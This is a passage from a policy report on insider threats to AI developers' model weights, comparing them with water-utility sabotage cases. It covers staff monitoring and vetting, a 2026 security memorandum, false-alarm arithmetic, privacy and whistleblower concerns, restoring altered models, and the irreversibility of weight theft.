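Researchers' ordinary work with model weights creates a similar problem. A researcher might load a checkpoint, copy it to another server, compress it and start an overnight job. Someone preparing to steal the model might take the same steps. Individual accounts would identify the person, which the Kansas logs could not, but that person would have permission to take those steps.

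A thief's activity differs from that of other staff mainly at the end, when the weights go somewhere they shouldn't. Monitoring is therefore much easier if the developer has made direct access rare. A request for the whole set of files stands out far more when most researchers use a narrow interface that never releases them than when 500 people load them every day.

### What monitoring and screening look for

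DHS advises water utilities to monitor what users do on their systems and, drawing on a CISA guide, lists three things to look for: attempts to gain extra permissions, unauthorised devices on the network, and attempts to reach material unrelated to a person's job. Checking for unauthorised devices might have exposed Rambler Gallo's connection to the Discovery Bay plant from his own computer. None of the three checks would necessarily have caught Linwei Ding at Google, who had permission to see confidential files and copied from them on his work laptop.

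DHS also recommends staff training, but it does not advise water utilities to run background checks. Nothing published about the four convicted water insiders suggests that a check at hiring would have ruled any of them out. Vitek Boden's grievance, for example, developed during and after the job that gave him his access.

Checks that continue after hiring could reveal more, particularly about people whom a competitor or foreign government is trying to recruit. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes stricter checks for people whose access could do more harm. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests involving dangerous weapons would answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards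 would receive the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire, a review of financial vulnerability and repeated checks while they hold the job.

Ding's case gives some support to repeated checks on staff. A review of his travel and business ties while he was meeting investors in China might have interrupted the theft, which had begun months earlier. The review would have worked only if he had answered honestly or Google had learned of the meetings some other way.

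AI developers are hiring more people for this work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites workforce data showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and that OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The increase shows that the companies take the threat more seriously than before, but it doesn't show whether the new staff can detect a theft.

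*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator. The job requires a US security clearance and experience with software that gathers security logs in one place, watches for sensitive data leaving the company, and flags people whose behaviour suddenly changes. The article also reports that some security officers want to check employees' social lives and finances, and even give them polygraph tests. Polygraphs are a poor choice because they measure signs of stress, and honest people can be nervous.

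In a statement on security for its government partnerships, OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, a far larger group than those who can reach the weights. This oversight could range from keeping logs to reading messages, and how much privacy people lose depends on which the company chooses. After the arrest over the recorder at OpenAI, researchers called instead for tighter control of what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

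Training staff to recognize recruitment attempts can help without treating every employee as a suspect. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, says recruiters rarely begin by asking for secrets. The first contact may come at a conference, over drinks or through a dating app. Warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive work and encouragement to keep secrets. O'Neill was describing approaches to executives, but an engineer with access to weights could be just as useful to a recruiter.

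### What the June 2026 memorandum orders

The US government has offered to help developers vet their staff. President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but one paragraph deals with protecting the most advanced American AI technologies.

That paragraph gives the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

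The agencies therefore have to develop partnerships, but no company has to accept one, and a partnership does not have to include vetting. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to screen a developer's employees or set a standard for who may handle weights. The baseline AI security practices it calls for are for the government's own national security agencies.

The deadline passed on 3 October, and there is little public evidence of what the agencies have done about staff. On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI developers against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Neither that statement nor the agency's public description of the centre responsible for these partnerships, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, mentions vetting. According to the description,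 the centre will work with industry on vulnerabilities and good security practice.

Nothing published shows that the government has vetted any AI developer's employees under the memorandum. Unpublished vetting arrangements may exist, since agencies have reasons to keep them quiet and the memorandum calls for a classified annex. The government has been more open about another threat that the memorandum names. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a warning about Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones.

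Experts questioned from the start whether the government would carry out the memorandum as written. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment written with Nguyen, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw a gap between the memorandum's wording and what people believed about its implementation. Horowitz was writing mainly about accountability for military AI, but the assessment also describes a dispute that could affect vetting. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how its models could be used. A developer in that position might hesitate to give the government personal information about its staff.

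A later voluntary accord, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, calls for developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord does not fill the gap because vetting is not one of the four layers, although outside auditors could choose to examine staff access.

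### False alarms

Even accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that a developer monitors 1,000 people for a year and one of them is stealing. The software flags 90% of thieves and only 2% of honest staff. On average, it will flag 0.9 thieves and 20 honest people, so the chance that a flagged person is a thief is

0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%

If the company has a thief only once every ten years, the chance that a flagged employee is the thief falls below half a percent. These rates are invented, but real ones would have to be very different to change the conclusion that most flagged employees are innocent. A manager who assumed that software with a 90% detection rate was right about 90% of the people it flagged would accuse many innocent colleagues.

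A second check considerably improves the odds that someone who is still flagged is a thief. An analyst could compare the flagged activity with the person's assigned work before telling anyone else. Suppose this clears 95% of the honest people and mistakenly clears 10% of the thieves.

| Average per year | One thief a year | One thief every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves flagged by the software | 0.9 | 0.09 |
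| Honest people flagged by the software | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a thief | 4% | 0.4% |
| Thieves left after the second check | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Honest people left after the second check | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a remaining person is a thief | 45% | 7% |

The second check helps this much only if it uses different information from the first. An analyst who looks at the same alert and agrees that it seems odd adds very little.

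False alarms are a reason not to punish people because of an alert alone, but a much weaker reason not to monitor them. An analyst might need a few days a year to quietly compare logs with work records for twenty false alarms, whereas suspending twenty people would damage their careers and teach everyone else to distrust the security team. Giving fewer people access also reduces the number of false alarms. If the developer monitored 50 people instead of 1,000, the software would flag about one honest person a year.

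### Privacy and secret evidence

Monitoring can record more than someone's use of weights. Just Security recommends that developers log what staff type into internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate sensitive information that isn't stored in any file. Such logs could include an engineer's questions about an illness, a divorce or a complaint against a manager. A developer can reduce the intrusion by limiting the closest monitoring to the systems that hold weights, and by requiring a second person's approval before an investigator reads anyone's conversations.

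Most leading American AI developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions certain outside background reports on a person must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence. He argued that a job candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

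Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation. This would help the developer but could be unfair to the employee. An engineer who lost access because of a secret recommendation could not point out, for example, that the investigators had confused them with someone of the same name. If developers adopt this arrangement, they should insist on an appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

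### Nationality and lost recruits

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer charged over the recorder, set off a debate about whether American AI companies employ too many foreigners. Some technology leaders described dependence on foreign staff as a security risk, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, Washington Post, 2026). Six months earlier, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them.

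Excluding foreigners would shrink the pool of researchers that American AI labs can hire. Just Security cites an estimate that, in 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. The Quincy Institute argues in a 2026 brief that excluding people by nationality harms the United States by shrinking its research capacity and encouraging China to develop its own. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists argues that when the government denies a scientist a research grant over affiliations, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, possibly from a hostile government.

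Anthropic briefly faced such a restriction in June 2026. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to release two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, Just Security reports.

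Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse access. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, of acting as a Saudi agent while at Twitter. Alfozan, whose case is unresolved, had a green card, and US export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. A rule based on that definition would not have restricted either man.

Supporters of vetting reply that it can examine conduct rather than nationality. Just Security cites US rules on defence exports, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from certain technical data, but regular travel to some countries or continuing business ties can. This is fairer than a ban but not neutral, because an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai will have more contacts to explain than one whose parents live in Texas. The best answer to this objection is to limit the strictest checks to the few people who can move weights,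 and to apply them to citizens as well. RAND's suggested caps for SL3 would limit that group to at most 170 people.

### Employees who report problems

Monitoring can also discourage people from reporting problems, which matters because colleagues are often an organisation's best way of detecting them. In Stoughton, other employees responded before chlorine levels became dangerous. At OpenAI, some staff had raised concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which cites five people familiar with the matter.

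Software that looks for sensitive documents leaving the company cannot easily tell an employee writing to a regulator from one helping a competitor. Staff who know this may keep quiet about problems, and the developer would then lose warnings that no software could provide. The danger is greatest if the managers an employee wants to criticise also control the monitoring.

This objection is strong against monitoring messages and documents, but it has little force against monitoring weights, because someone who wants to expose a safety problem may need an email or a test result but rarely needs the weights themselves. A developer can therefore monitor its weight files closely and still give staff a confidential reporting channel run by people outside the security team.

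### Restoring a plant

When monitoring fails, a water utility can usually recover from misuse. Staff first disconnect remote access and operate the pumps from switches at the plant, so that the intruder cannot undo their work. They then compare the plant's settings with written records to find less obvious changes, such as the filter that was off in Kansas.

After the restart, operators can discard the first water until tests show it is clean. If poorly treated water has already entered the pipes, they flush it out through hydrants and test samples from several places. Customers may have to boil their water in the meantime.

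Idaho National Laboratory judged that some systems in Kansas were probably unavailable until staff restarted them, though the utility said customers' water was unaffected. Recovery has limits even for water systems. Flushing the pipes does not help someone who has already drunk contaminated water, and repairs at Maroochy did not bring back the marine life the sewage had killed.

### Restoring an altered model

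A developer whose model has been altered but not stolen is in a similar position to the Kansas utility. The developer can take the model out of service, remove the insider's access and load an earlier version. xAI did something like this when it restored Grok's instructions.

Restoring weights takes more preparation. The developer needs a copy that the insider could not reach, and a way to show that nobody has changed it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one of a trillion parameters produces a different hash. The developer can therefore compare the copy's hash with one recorded when it approved the model. This check works only if the insider cannot also replace the recorded hash.

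Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step. If someone corrupts the training data, each new checkpoint will still match its hash, even though the model is damaged. The developer then has to work out when the interference began, remove the bad data and retrain from a checkpoint saved before that point. If a saboteur began on day 30 of a training run and the developer noticed on day 80, the developer would lose at least 50 days' work. If it couldn't tell when the interference began, it might have to restart the whole run.

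### Why stolen weights cannot be recalled

Restarting systems or restoring a backup cannot undo the theft of model weights. The developer has nothing to restore because it still has its own model, and the thief has an identical copy that runs without any connection to the developer. Cancelling the thief's account or changing the original model has no effect on the stolen copy. Anyone who has the files can copy them again for almost nothing, and no test can prove that every copy has been deleted.

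A developer can still try to trace a copy. It can give each recipient a version of the weights with slightly different changes that do not affect performance, so that it can identify the source of a leaked file. Arthur Mensch said that the Mistral model leaked in 2024 carried a watermark of this general kind. If the developer can see only a model's answers, it can ask unusual questions and compare the answers with those of its own model. Further training can weaken both kinds of evidence, and neither method works on a copy that a government keeps on a private network.

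Tracing is useful mainly because it may identify someone subject to a court's orders. A judge can order a former employee to hand over devices and accounts, as in xAI's suit against Xuechen Li, or order a company to stop using stolen files. Such orders work best when few people have the files and all of them fear being punished for disobeying. They do little against anonymous people who have downloaded a public copy, and almost nothing against a foreign intelligence service.

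Prosecution may deter other insiders, but it does not recover what was stolen. Ding's conviction did not establish that every copy of Google's files had been destroyed. The developer can still reduce the harm from a stolen model. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, the developer can warn the companies whose software is at risk and use its own copy to help them fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. This requires the developer to admit the theft quickly, which its lawyers and investors may not want.

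### From the act to a charge

Prosecutors charged Travnichek two years after the Kansas shutdown, whereas FBI agents arrested Alfozan less than two weeks after he allegedly planted the recorder.

| Case | Date of the act | Arrest or indictment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas shutdown | 27 March 2019 | 31 March 2021 | Two years and four days |
| Stoughton chlorine pump | 29 November 2022 | March 2024 | More than 15 months |
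| Google files | From 21 May 2022 | March 2024 | More than 21 months after the first upload |
| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | About 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | About 11 days |

The recorder case was unusually easy to investigate because staff found a physical device and cameras covered the area. In Kansas, investigators had to connect a shared login to one person's phone. The FBI also had a reason to hurry in the recorder case, since the suspect was due to fly abroad within days, and prosecutors began with a criminal complaint, which allows an arrest before a grand jury has considered the case. Ding's case took almost as long as the one in Kansas, so the speed of the recorder case does not show that AI developers catch insiders faster than water utilities do.

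Even 11 days is too slow to prevent a theft of weights, which may take only hours. Speed still matters if the thief has not yet passed the files on. The hypothetical engineer who copied the weights to a drive joined the rival two weeks after giving notice, so a developer that checked its logs on the day of the notice would have had two weeks to get a court order for the drive. If the engineer had already uploaded the files elsewhere, seizing the drive would not recover those copies.
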